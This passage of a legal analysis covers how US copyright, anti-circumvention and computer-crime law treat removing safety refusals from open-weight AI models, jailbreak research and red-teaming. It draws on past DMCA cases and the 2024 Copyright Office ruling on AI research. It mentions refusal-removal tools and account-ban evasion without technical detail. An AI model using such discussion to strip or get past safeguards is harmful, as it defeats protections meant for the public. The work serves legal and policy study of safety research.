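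On this reading, papers that measure how easily a model's refusals can be removed would be lawful, and so would much of the code published with them. But private plaintiffs do not have to accept the government's view, and the New York court in the DVD case had already treated the programmers' motives as irrelevant. The department added in a footnote that academic work is not automatically immune, and that it remained free to decide what someone's real purpose was.

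Code repositories would face much more risk. The free tool that automated refusal removal in late 2025 has essentially one function, so it would probably meet the design test whatever its author intended. General fine-tuning software would not, because businesses use it for many other things, but it could still meet the marketing test if its supplier promoted it as a way to remove refusals.

The commercial-use test suits research poorly because only commercial value counts. A script that lets universities check one another's measurements may have great scientific value but no commercial value. The distributor of a tool that security companies pay to use for red teaming would have a stronger defense.

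A modified model is probably not a circumvention tool, because its users have nothing left to circumvent. It resembles a decrypted copy of a film more than the software that decrypted it. Uploading the film may infringe its copyright, but a model's license may permit sharing altered versions. The distribution ban could therefore punish someone for distributing a little-used script but not for uploading a modified model that a million people download.

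The result could also depend on the form of the upload. Some people share only a small file of changes, which users combine with the original model. That file removes a safeguard from the user's copy, so it looks more like a circumvention tool than a full altered model does. Similarly, a company that altered customers' own models for a fee would be supplying a circumvention service, whereas Abliteration sells access to a model it has already altered.

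### Felten's paper on music watermarks

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, invited the public to try to defeat several technologies for protecting digital music. Some were watermarks, hidden signals that a player reads to determine how a recording may be used. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, entered with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. They concluded that they had defeated some of the technologies, but SDMI disputed this. A workshop in Pittsburgh accepted their paper for presentation in April 2001.

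The company Verance already had one of the watermarks in commercial use. One of its officers wrote to Felten that the paper's measurements were unnecessarily detailed and would mainly help people who wanted to break the system. Three days later Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote a more threatening letter on behalf of SDMI. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) acknowledged that the team's motives appeared to be scientific, but warned that publication would break the contest's terms and could expose the team to action under the DMCA. He asked them to withdraw the paper and make sure that the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to the workshop's program chair, the commander of the Navy laboratory where the chair worked, Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department.

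Two weeks of negotiation followed. In the *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2001), the researchers' lawyer said Verance's chief executive had claimed that merely submitting the paper violated the DMCA. Princeton's general counsel described daily and sometimes hourly conversations, and Rice hired outside lawyers. The program chair pulled the paper, and a higher committee reinstated it the next day.

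The authors themselves withdrew the paper on 26 April. Felten (2001) told the workshop that litigation was costly, slow and uncertain "regardless of the merits of the other side's case", and that the industry had also threatened the organizers and the authors' employers. Oppenheim said the same day that SDMI had never intended to sue (Salon 2001).

In June the researchers and USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, sued the industry groups and the government. They asked the court to declare that they had a right to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented them. The industry promised not to sue over a version of the paper accepted for a USENIX conference, and the team presented it there in August. The two sides also nearly signed a formal agreement, but only the industry wanted it to end the lawsuit.

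Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case that November after a hearing that lasted less than 25 minutes, according to an EFF statement circulated on the Politech mailing list. Brown found no real dispute to decide because the defendants had repeatedly said they would not sue. He compared the researchers to "modern day Don Quixotes". The team did not appeal. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) quotes Felten as saying that the researchers would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and industry at their word.

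The letter delayed publication by about four months, though a copy of the paper had already leaked online. It had this effect regardless of whether the DMCA covered academic papers. Oppenheim's side could make the threat easily and, by withdrawing it, could keep a court from deciding the question. Conference organizers and university lawyers also had power over publication, and they had less reason than the researchers to accept a legal risk for the paper.

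It is harder to say how many other researchers the episode deterred. In declarations summarized in EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had withheld serious flaws in HDCP, a system for protecting digital video. Alan Cox, a British programmer at the software company Red Hat, said he had refused to serve on a USENIX program committee for fear of prosecution. But both men were helping one side of a lawsuit. The Justice Department also pointed out that Felten had published a detailed account of breaking a protection system, yet declined to write a more general article for *Scientific American*. The department took this as evidence that the fear was not genuine. It seems at least as likely that researchers could not tell which publications were risky because the law was so unclear.

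### The arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov

Felten's case was still pending when the government began one of the first criminal prosecutions under Section 1201, against Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer and graduate student who worked for the Moscow software company ElcomSoft. According to Publishers Weekly's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002), ElcomSoft sold a $99 program that removed the restrictions on Adobe e-books, and Adobe complained. On 15 July 2001 Sklyarov gave a talk about e-book security at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and the FBI arrested him shortly afterward.

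The charge concerned the program, not the talk. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a single count of trafficking under Section 1201(b) and reported that Sklyarov was being held without bail (*Russian Man Charged in California under Digital Millennium Copyright Act*). Programmers protested, and within days Adobe joined the EFF in calling for Sklyarov's release, but prosecutors continued. In August a grand jury indicted Sklyarov and ElcomSoft on five counts. The EFF calculated that Sklyarov faced up to 25 years in prison and a $2.25 million fine.

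That December, prosecutors agreed to eventually drop the charges against Sklyarov in return for his truthful testimony in the case against ElcomSoft. EFF's *U.S. v. ElcomSoft & Sklyarov Archive* describes his five months in the United States as an enforced stay. According to the admissions published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Sklyarov developed the program as a practical application of his doctoral research, partly to demonstrate weaknesses in the protection, and much of his DEF CON talk came from the same dissertation. But the program's only use was to make unprotected copies, and ElcomSoft sold it.

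ElcomSoft stood trial in December 2002. Its president and Sklyarov testified that they had not thought the program was illegal. According to *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002), a summary of press coverage, the judge told jurors to convict only if the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to break the law. The jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. Out-Law News reported that jurors thought the program broke the law but found no criminal intent, and that the foreman called the statute confusing.

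The acquittal did little to reassure people who make similar tools. *ElcomSoft gets off* (2002), a commentary on a Linux news site, argued that companies had seen that the DMCA could lead to arrests and expensive trials even for defendants who won. One reader replied that the judge's definition of "willful" would make future prosecutions harder, but conceded that the verdict set no precedent. That definition would not help a defendant in a civil suit, where the plaintiff does not have to prove willfulness. If the jurors were right about the program, ElcomSoft could have lost such a suit on the same facts.

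The prosecution also worried researchers who sold nothing. At the November hearing, Felten's lawyer said the arrest had left the team unsure where the line was. Brown thought the two cases were as different as "night and day", because ElcomSoft had sold the public a program for getting around restrictions, while Felten's team published for other scientists. That distinction works for these two cases, but it is harder to apply to the many AI researchers who post working code for free, where both scientists and the public can download it.

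### Tool offenses in cybercrime law

Cybercrime laws generally depend more on the supplier's state of mind. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that more than 70 countries have joined, requires members to criminalize supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. The offense applies only if the supplier acts intentionally and without right, and intends the program to be used for such a crime. The article expressly excludes tools for the authorized testing or protection of a computer system. Its drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought this would make prosecution too difficult.

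Germany's ban, section 202c of its criminal code, alarmed security professionals when it took effect in 2007. It punishes people who prepare data theft or interception by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such an offense. Security testers often use the same programs as attackers, so several testers, including the head of a security company and a computer-science lecturer, brought constitutional complaints.

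In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the complaints because the law did not threaten the complainants' work. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for crime, not merely because it is suitable for crime. That intention must be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or marketing. The court added that testers who work with a client's consent lack the intent to prepare an offense, even if they use real malware. Unlike Brown's dismissal, this ruling gave researchers a usable statement of the law.

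The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act goes further. Section 3A covers anyone who makes or supplies an article intending it to be used for a computer offense, and anyone who supplies one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. A researcher who publishes a popular security tool may well believe that some criminal will eventually use it, and so has to rely on prosecutors and courts to read "likely" strictly.

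None of these laws clearly covers safeguard removal, because each depends on some other offense, such as entering a computer without permission, intercepting data or disrupting a system. People who alter a downloaded model on their own computers commit none of these offenses, so a tool that only removes refusals is not a tool for committing a computer crime. The German offense of data theft covers only data not meant for the offender, and developers publish open weights for everyone. The British offense of impairing a program applies only if someone else is responsible for the computer and has not agreed to the act.

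A modified model could count as a banned tool if its supplier offered it for breaking into computers. The British definition of an "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so it would cover model weights. Someone who sold an altered GLM-5.3 on a criminal forum might therefore be liable in Britain. In Germany, the outcome could depend on whether someone had altered the model for breaking into computers or had only removed its refusals in general. These laws would not apply to a model supplied to help make a weapon or commit fraud by post, because those crimes are not computer offenses.

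### Purpose, intent or effect

A law could ban the supply of safeguard-removal tools based on the tool's purpose, the supplier's intent or the effect of the release. A purpose rule is the easiest to apply, since a court can examine the tool itself. But if the forbidden purpose were removing safeguards, the rule would cover a university that publishes a tool to measure how models fail as well as a criminal who publishes one for customers. If the forbidden purpose were crime, the rule would cover almost no tools, because they work just as well for lawful uses.

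An intent requirement separates those two publishers better. It would protect Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, and it could reach a seller who advertised an altered model to fraudsters. The German court's requirement of outward evidence is a useful safeguard because a researcher can show a protocol, a paper and a limited release, and does not have to persuade a prosecutor about private motives after an arrest.

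The main weakness of an intent rule is that much of the supply comes from people who may not want anyone to commit a crime. The three accounts that made about half of the repackaged models in the 10a Labs study could be run by hobbyists, and a prosecutor might find no evidence of criminal intent. Britain's belief standard would cover more of these people, but it would also cover researchers who acknowledge the risk that others will misuse their work.

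An effect rule would focus on what matters most, how much harm a release makes possible. It could treat a finished model that anyone can run more strictly than a paper that only specialists can use. But nobody knows the effect at the time of publication, because it depends on what other people build. If liability depended on later harm, a careful researcher could be liable because their code became unexpectedly popular, while a reckless uploader could escape liability because nobody copied their work. A rule based on foreseeable effect would be fairer, but researchers would have to predict how a court might judge their forecasts.

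Of the three, intent shown by outward conduct best separates research from deliberate supply to wrongdoers, but it does very little about free uploads by people who are indifferent to how others use them. To reach those uploads, a legislature would need a separate rule about releasing finished models, which it could write without restricting papers or research code.

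## Research exceptions and the three-yearly exemption process

To keep Section 1201 from blocking legitimate research, Congress wrote permanent exceptions into the statute, three of which cover kinds of technical research, and told the Librarian of Congress to consider temporary exemptions every three years. People who alter AI models need neither if safety training is not an access control, but no court has settled that question, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on AI systems. Both arrangements are also worth studying because a legislature that wanted to ban safeguard removal but allow research would face the same drafting problem.

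### Three permanent exceptions for researchers

Section 1201(f) covers reverse engineering, which means studying a finished program to work out how it functions. Someone with a lawful right to use a program may get past an access control solely to identify the parts that an independently written program needs in order to work with it. The information must not already be readily available. The person may also build tools for this purpose and share both tools and findings, but only to make programs work together. Safety researchers would rarely qualify, because a team that removes a model's refusals to see how much it would help with a cyberattack is not trying to make two programs work together.

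Section 1201(g) covers encryption research and sets more conditions. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted work lawfully, must need to circumvent the protection to do the research, and must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. The research can still go ahead if the owner refuses. It must not infringe copyright or break any other law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. A court then weighs the researcher's training or employment in the field, whether and when the copyright owner received the findings, and how the researcher shared them.

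Under the statute, sharing findings in a way "reasonably calculated to advance the state of knowledge" about encryption counts in a researcher's favor, while sharing them in a way that makes infringement or a breach of security easier counts against the researcher. A detailed paper on a flaw can have both effects, so researchers cannot easily predict how a court would judge its publication.

The statute also defines encryption narrowly, as scrambling and unscrambling information with mathematical formulas or algorithms. The watermarks that Felten's team studied hide a signal in the music without scrambling it, so this exception would have been a doubtful defense for that work. The exception would not help someone who alters an open-weight model, because the weights are not encrypted.

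Section 1201(j) covers security testing, which means accessing a computer or network solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the authorization of its owner or operator. Here too, the tester may not infringe copyright or break another law. A court considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester handled them in a way that made lawbreaking easier. Warning the public does not count in the tester's favor under either factor.

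The authorization requirement is ambiguous when researchers test software on their own computers, since they could argue that their own permission is enough. In *Reimerdes*, the DVD case of 2000, the judge considered the film studios' permission instead, noting that the defendants had neither sought nor received it. The judge also found that their decryption program had nothing to do with testing computers, and rejected defenses based on the other two exceptions. The defendants had not done the reverse engineering themselves and had made no evident effort to give any results to the copyright owners. Because they published a hacker magazine, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a university laboratory, but it would not have reassured a cautious university lawyer.

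In a 2017 study of Section 1201, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress widen the security-testing exception, ease its authorization requirement, and drop or clarify its list of factors. Congress has not done so. The permanent exceptions have one advantage over the temporary exemptions because they cover some tools. For example, an encryption researcher may write a circumvention program and give it to collaborators or to someone checking the results.

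### How the Librarian grants an exemption

The House Commerce Committee worried that a flat ban on circumvention would stop people from making lawful uses of copyrighted works, so Congress added what the committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of a particular class of works if the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, their ability to make noninfringing uses.

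The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) opened the current round and describes the procedure. Anyone may file a petition, which can be a short, plain statement of what the petitioner wants to do and what prevents it. The Office sorts the petitions into proposed classes and publishes them. Supporters then file their full legal arguments and evidence, opponents respond, and supporters reply. After public hearings by video, the Register consults NTIA and sends a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the rule. In the 2024 round, 14 months passed between the deadline for new petitions and the final rule.

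The Register first has to define the class, starting from a broad statutory category such as literary works, which includes computer programs. Congress wanted classes to be narrower than these categories, but not too narrow. For example, "motion pictures" could be a class, but Westerns could not. The Register may also limit a class to certain users or purposes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, some exemptions are possible only because it can limit them in this way.

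The evidence then has to establish four things:

1. The class includes at least some works that copyright protects.
2. The proposed use is likely to be noninfringing. A merely plausible argument is not enough, and the Register will not break new ground on fair use.
3. The ban on circumvention causes the harm. Harm from market trends or other technological changes does not count.
4. The harm is already occurring, or will probably occur within three years.

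To assess the harm, the Register weighs factors listed in the statute. These include whether works are available for use (particularly for archives, preservation and education), how the ban affects criticism, teaching and research, and how circumvention would affect the works' market value. The Librarian may add other factors.

In practice, supporters of an exemption have to provide most of the evidence, and they must show that harm is more likely than not. Inconveniences and individual cases are not enough. Congress said that predictions of future harm should support an exemption only when the evidence is "highly specific, strong and persuasive". This standard is hard to meet in a new field, where few people have yet tried the research that the law might block.

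Exemptions expire after three years, but since 2018 a streamlined process has made most of them easy to renew. A single person with relevant experience can request renewal by filing a brief explanation and signing a declaration that the exemption is still needed and that nothing material has changed. If nobody requests renewal, the exemption ends. In the 2024 round, no one asked to renew an exemption that let video-game players with physical disabilities use alternative controllers, so the Register did not recommend it again. The number of exemptions has grown from two in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024.

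### Security research, from music CDs to most devices

The exemption for security research grew out of a 2005 scandal in which the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers, where other malicious programs could exploit it. J. Alex Halderman, one of Felten's graduate students at Princeton, had found security problems in the software before another researcher published them, but he delayed publishing for several weeks to consult lawyers about the DMCA, according to the EFF.

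Felten and Halderman asked for an exemption, and the Librarian granted one in 2006. It covered music CDs whose access controls created or exploited security flaws in personal computers, and it let researchers circumvent those controls solely to test, investigate or correct the flaws in good faith. The Librarian granted it partly because it was unclear whether the permanent exception for security testing, which concerns access to a computer, would apply to the protection on a disc.

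At that time every exemption had to be justified again in each round. The 2010 rule dropped music CDs and covered video games on personal computers, some of which used copy-protection software with similar problems. It also added two conditions. Researchers had to use what they learned primarily to promote the security of a computer's owner or operator, and handle it in a way that did not facilitate copyright infringement or other violations of law. Both conditions were adapted from factors that the permanent exception only tells a court to consider. The 2012 rule contained no exemption for security research.

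The 2015 rule was the first to cover computer programs in general, after petitions from Felten, Halderman, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and other computer scientists, but the Librarian restricted it to consumer products (including voting machines), motor vehicles, and implantable medical devices that no patient would use. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm, use the results primarily for the security or safety of such devices or their users, and comply with every other applicable law. Research on anything other than voting machines could not begin for a year, which gave the federal agencies responsible for vehicles and medical devices time to prepare.

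Felten and Halderman asked for fewer restrictions in the next round. The rule published by the U.S. Copyright Office (2018) removed the list of devices. It covered programs on any lawfully acquired device, or on someone else's computer system with the owner's or operator's authorization. It still required an "environment designed to avoid any harm", but dropped the word "controlled", which researchers had feared would exclude tests outside a laboratory.

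Before the 2021 rule, a researcher who broke another law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while testing a device also lost the exemption, so one mistake could lead to two kinds of liability. Under the 2021 rule, the researcher keeps the exemption, but the rule states that it is no defense to liability under other laws.

The exemption therefore took 12 years to expand from music CDs to nearly all lawfully acquired devices. It would now suit much private work on open-weight models, if that work needs an exemption. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 on computers they were entitled to use, for the stated purpose of measuring a danger and warning others. To qualify, they would have to show that the weights are a computer program and that removable refusals are a "security flaw or vulnerability". That argument is reasonably strong for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but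 much weaker for research on whether a model treats racial groups differently. This gap led to the 2023 petition.

### The petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would permit circumventing access controls on generative AI models solely to study bias. Weiss wanted researchers to be able to share techniques that expose and correct biases, and accepted that the exemption should include measures against misuse. Weiss filed no opening comment and did not appear at the hearings, so other groups largely determined how the proposal developed.

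HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, supported the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy. All three wanted it to cover more than bias, and mentioned copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful output that might not count as a security problem. The Hacking Policy Council first called this "alignment" research, then changed the term to "trustworthiness" research, which a group of academic researchers, including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, considered better known and broader. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted to include AI systems that do not generate content.

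The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; the two organizations that license encryption for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of entertainment-industry groups. They objected that the proposal covered almost any computer. The disc-encryption organizations pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into Blu-ray players and televisions, so an exemption for "AI systems" might let people bypass the protection on films. The opponents also argued that supporters had not identified any access control that blocked their research, and that Congress should decide questions about such a new technology.

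The Justice Department's computer-crime and intellectual-property section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote a letter stressing the value of the research. NTIA went further and supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

The Register accepted "trustworthiness" as a workable category because the studies in the record used similar methods to look for hate speech, malware and bad medical advice. But the Register narrowed the proposed class to generative AI, because supporters had given no specific example of blocked research on other systems. The class would also cover only hosted models, because supporters had not shown that the law hindered the research already under way on open models.

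The Hacking Policy Council had suggested limiting the exemption to lawfully acquired devices, or to systems whose owner or operator had authorized the research. This limit made part of the proposal pointless, because the researchers were complaining about hosted services whose operators did not want them there. The exemption would not cover their research without the operator's permission, and with permission they would not need an exemption.

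### Why the Register refused

The Register considered the research valuable and probably noninfringing, but the petition failed on causation. Supporters had to show that they could do their research if Section 1201 did not prohibit it, but the obstacle in the record appeared to be companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts.

A Section 1201 exemption would have left the companies in the following two cases just as free to close accounts. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The paper does not report that the researchers considered getting around the suspensions and held back for legal reasons. The image-generation company Midjourney twice banned Reid Southen, who was showing that its product reproduced copyrighted images. Southen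 opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the record contained no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under Section 1201.

The Register also found, for the reasons set out earlier, that most of the research did not involve circumventing an access control, so Section 1201's ban probably did not apply to it. The Register thought an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside it was breaking the law. This objection is sound, because if the Librarian had exempted "trustworthiness research" on hosted models, a company might have argued that a hobbyist who jailbreaks its chatbot must be violating Section 1201.

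NTIA and the Register disagreed most sharply about whether Section 1201 deters independent testing. The academic researchers had written that fear of Section 1201 discouraged such testing, as did fear of losing accounts. NTIA believed them and added that the terms of service did not make Section 1201 irrelevant, because a company can usually recover less for breach of a user agreement than under the copyright statute. The Register called the researchers' statements vague, since they did not identify any study that someone had abandoned because of Section 1201. One of the researchers' papers had cited the filing of Weiss's petition as evidence of the problem, and the Register replied that a petition cannot prove the harm it alleges.

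The Register's argument about hosted models was stronger. Researchers had published many tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, and no company appeared to have used Section 1201 against them. But requiring specific examples can miss real deterrence, because people rarely publish accounts of studies they decided not to begin. The Sony BMG delay became known only because Halderman's work was far advanced and the flaw became a scandal.

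NTIA also wanted to drop the requirement that researchers use lawfully acquired devices or have the operator's permission. That would have resolved the contradiction in the proposal, but the Register had serious reservations about authorizing work on servers that researchers had no legal right to use. Running a large model is expensive, so heavy testing could raise the operator's costs, and the operator might then cut free or cheap access for everyone. This objection does not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model and pays for the computing.

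As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register to read the existing security-research exemption as covering some trustworthiness research. NTIA argued that biased or infringing output could count as a security flaw, since correcting it would improve the system's "security or safety". The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The Register added that the exemption would exclude most work on hosted models anyway, because it requires a lawfully acquired device or authorization.

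Researchers who use open-weight models can easily meet this requirement, so NTIA's reading would help them more than the people it was meant for. The Register did not say the reading was wrong, and a researcher who had to defend a bias study on an altered model could still argue it in court.

Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the denial was not a judgment on the research, telling reporters that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters welcomed the Register's view that common techniques such as jailbreak prompts fall outside the ban. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warned that researchers still had no clear safe harbor. Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking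 encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security. The center runs the Hacking Policy Council, which was on the losing side of the decision, but the warning is accurate. A company that shipped an encrypted model inside a phone or a car would have a far stronger case that the model is protected by an access control than Z.ai has for GLM-5.3.

### The current round

The Register invited AI researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for that round closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and would consider ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and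 replies on 22 March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

None of the classes described in press coverage concerns AI safety research. In the investment newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) names six of the ten: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions that track what people watch, video games (two classes) and repair. One of the four unnamed classes could still concern AI.

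An existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the encryption on films and e-books to analyze large collections by computer. The Association of American Publishers raised the use of such collections to train AI models. The Copyright Office confirmed that researchers may circumvent access controls to compile training data, within the exemption's other limits. This helps people who build models in universities but does not address altering a finished model.

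The security-research exemption seems likely to be renewed for another three years. The computer scientist Specter petitioned for its renewal, as did Blaze and Bellovin, who had both petitioned in 2015. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The device maker Philips, the trade association AdvaMed and a group of entertainment associations submitted new evidence on that exemption, which the Office thought might cast doubt on its earlier findings. Hospitals and independent repair companies must now prove their case again. Anyone who relies on an exemption for long-term work faces the same risk, because well-funded opponents can reopen the question every three years.

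### No exemption for tools

An exemption covers only people who circumvent an access control. The Librarian has no power to exempt anyone from the distribution ban, and under the statute an exemption is no defense to a claim under any other part of Section 1201. The Librarian could therefore permit only private alteration, one of the four acts that a law on safeguard removal might address. An exemption would not protect someone who released code or offered to remove safeguards for others.

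This assumes that researchers can make their own tools. Many of the security researchers who petitioned over the years could, because that was their expertise, but scholars in other fields often cannot. Rachael Samberg and Timothy Vollmer, who work with the film and e-book exemptions, told the Register that one project had spent a large part of its grant paying students to do the decryption and check its quality. A scholar elsewhere who bought the same books would have to pay thousands of dollars to repeat the process.

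An AI exemption with the same limit would favor well-staffed laboratories, as the distribution ban does. A political scientist who wanted to test how an altered model handles propaganda might be able to afford the computing but not know how to alter the model. The field would then lose some of the people best placed to judge particular harms.

The 2024 rule contains a partial solution. A university that has lawfully decrypted a collection of films or books may now let researchers at other nonprofit universities work with it through secure connections and individual logins. It may not let them download the works, and it must protect the collection as carefully as its own highly confidential information, or to a standard agreed with copyright owners. The Register set these limits because copies might leak and damage the market for the works.

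The same arrangement would suit modified models. A university could alter a model, keep the weights on its own servers and let outside researchers query it, so that they could check published results without the model circulating. Researchers who study how refusal works inside a model would need access to the weights themselves, but they are also the people most likely to be able to make their own modified copy.

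### A model for AI law?

Much of the process is worth copying. Opponents can test researchers' claims in public, and in 2024 this showed that the problems researchers had blamed on copyright law came mostly from companies' control of accounts. A legislature that acted on the petition alone might have passed an exemption that changed nothing. An exemption's conditions can also be loosened over time. The device list and one-year delay in the 2015 rule made it easier to grant a broad exemption while the risks were still uncertain, and both were gone three years later.

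The three-year cycle is poorly suited to AI, however. The free tool that automated refusal removal appeared in late 2025, a year after one rule and two years before the next. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about four days after petitions closed in August 2026. A researcher who discovered the need for an exemption because of that model would probably have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030. By then the model would be mainly of historical interest. An agency could shorten the delay by accepting petitions at any time and granting provisional permission while it gathered evidence.

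A more basic problem is that the process starts from prohibition. If Congress had banned safeguard removal and left research to a similar rulemaking, Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 would have been illegal until somebody petitioned for an exemption, proved that the ban caused harm, and won. Proving harm would be especially difficult because researchers would have to document studies they had not dared to carry out. Congress would do better to put a permanent exception for private research in the statute and let an agency adjust its conditions as evidence accumulated. The conditions in the security-research exemption would be a good start, particularly the requirements to avoid harm during the work and to use the results primarily for safety.

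An AI regulator would also need a different remit from the Copyright Office's, because it would have to compare the danger of a particular kind of research with what the public would learn from it. The Copyright Office has to consider the market for creative works, and the factors it considers do not include cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2018 the Office observed that many of the activities people asked about seemed to "have little to do with the consumption of creative content". It can hear from other agencies, as it did about cars and medical devices in 2015, but it has to decide a copyright question.

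The Librarian of Congress cannot waive a contract or any statute outside copyright, so even a successful petition in 2024 would have left researchers exposed to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and to the loss of their accounts. Only prosecutors, Congress and the companies could remove those risks.

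## Safe harbors for good-faith security research

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects researchers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of their accounts. The US Justice Department, some national legislatures and many software companies have given security researchers this kind of protection, and AI researchers have been asking for the same since 2024.

Existing safe harbors assume that the researcher is testing someone else's computer system. They suit tests of hosted models fairly well but offer little to someone who alters a downloaded model. That person usually needs nobody's permission to use the computer, and reporting the problem first will not repair the copies already in circulation. A safe harbor helps such a researcher mainly when the method also works on hosted models or the license lets the developer sue.

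### What a safe harbor promises

The protection a safe harbor offers depends on who grants it. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, but they cannot stop a private lawsuit. A legislature can change the law, though only within its jurisdiction. A company can give up its own claims and leave researchers' accounts open, but it cannot bind the police or another company.

HackerOne has written standard safe-harbor promises for the organizations whose bug-reporting programs it runs. It recommends that a promise apply automatically to good-faith research, that the organization not be the only judge of good faith, and that it not be able to withdraw the protection afterward. In return, researchers usually have to limit their testing to the systems the organization lists, avoid harming users, copy no more data than they need, and report a flaw before publishing it.

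### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

Most American safe harbors are a response to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Among other things, the Act punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. Courts long disagreed about whether people broke this law if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. Under the broader reading, violating a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

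The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used a valid login to search a law-enforcement database for license-plate information in return for money, against department policy. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information by computer and only his purpose was improper. The majority described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under this test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. The dissenters compared Van Buren to a trespasser who has permission to enter land for one purpose and uses it for another.

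In a footnote to the ruling, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make information off limits under the Act, or whether a contract can too. An employer that forbids staff to open a certain folder under any circumstances might therefore be able to invoke the Act, even if the folder has no password.

*Van Buren* removed much of the risk for people who test hosted models. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) came out the year before the decision, so it had to allow for both readings of the law when it examined attacks on a paid online service. Subscribers who send jailbreak prompts now have a good defense, because the operator lets them send prompts and objects only to what they ask. Their position would be much weaker if a prompt gave them another customer's data, or if they continued after the operator had clearly told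 them to stop.

### A model on one's own computer

The Act also covers a researcher's laptop, because it applies to any computer connected to the internet. But the laptop's owner decides who may use it. A developer such as Z.ai may object to what someone does with its model, but it has no authority over access to that person's computer. Altering the model there is therefore not unauthorized access, even if the license forbids it.

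The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as published by GovInfo, also punishes anyone who sends a program or command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a computer. A developer might describe the loss of a model's refusals as damage to the file, but it is not unauthorized damage because the computer's owner has authorized the change.

Using someone else's computers complicates this slightly, and many researchers will have to, because altering a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes data-center hardware from a cloud company or a university cluster. They have permission to use those machines, and *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a rule about the purpose of that use, such as a ban on making harmful models, is not enough for a crime. The footnote leaves a little doubt about rules that close off part of a system entirely. The more practical risk is that the cloud company closes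 the account or the university disciplines the researcher.

The Act does not directly cover the other three activities either. It bans trafficking, with intent to defraud, in passwords and similar means of entering a computer, but a paper, a script or a modified model does not let anyone into a particular system. Someone who used a modified model to break into a company's network would violate the Act, but whoever supplied the model would generally be liable only for helping deliberately, for instance as part of a conspiracy.

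### The Justice Department's charging policy

A May 2022 US Department of Justice policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, says that federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges under that act if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be.

The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on the security-research exemption, so the main conditions are the same. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily for the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of their users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a product's owner does not qualify.

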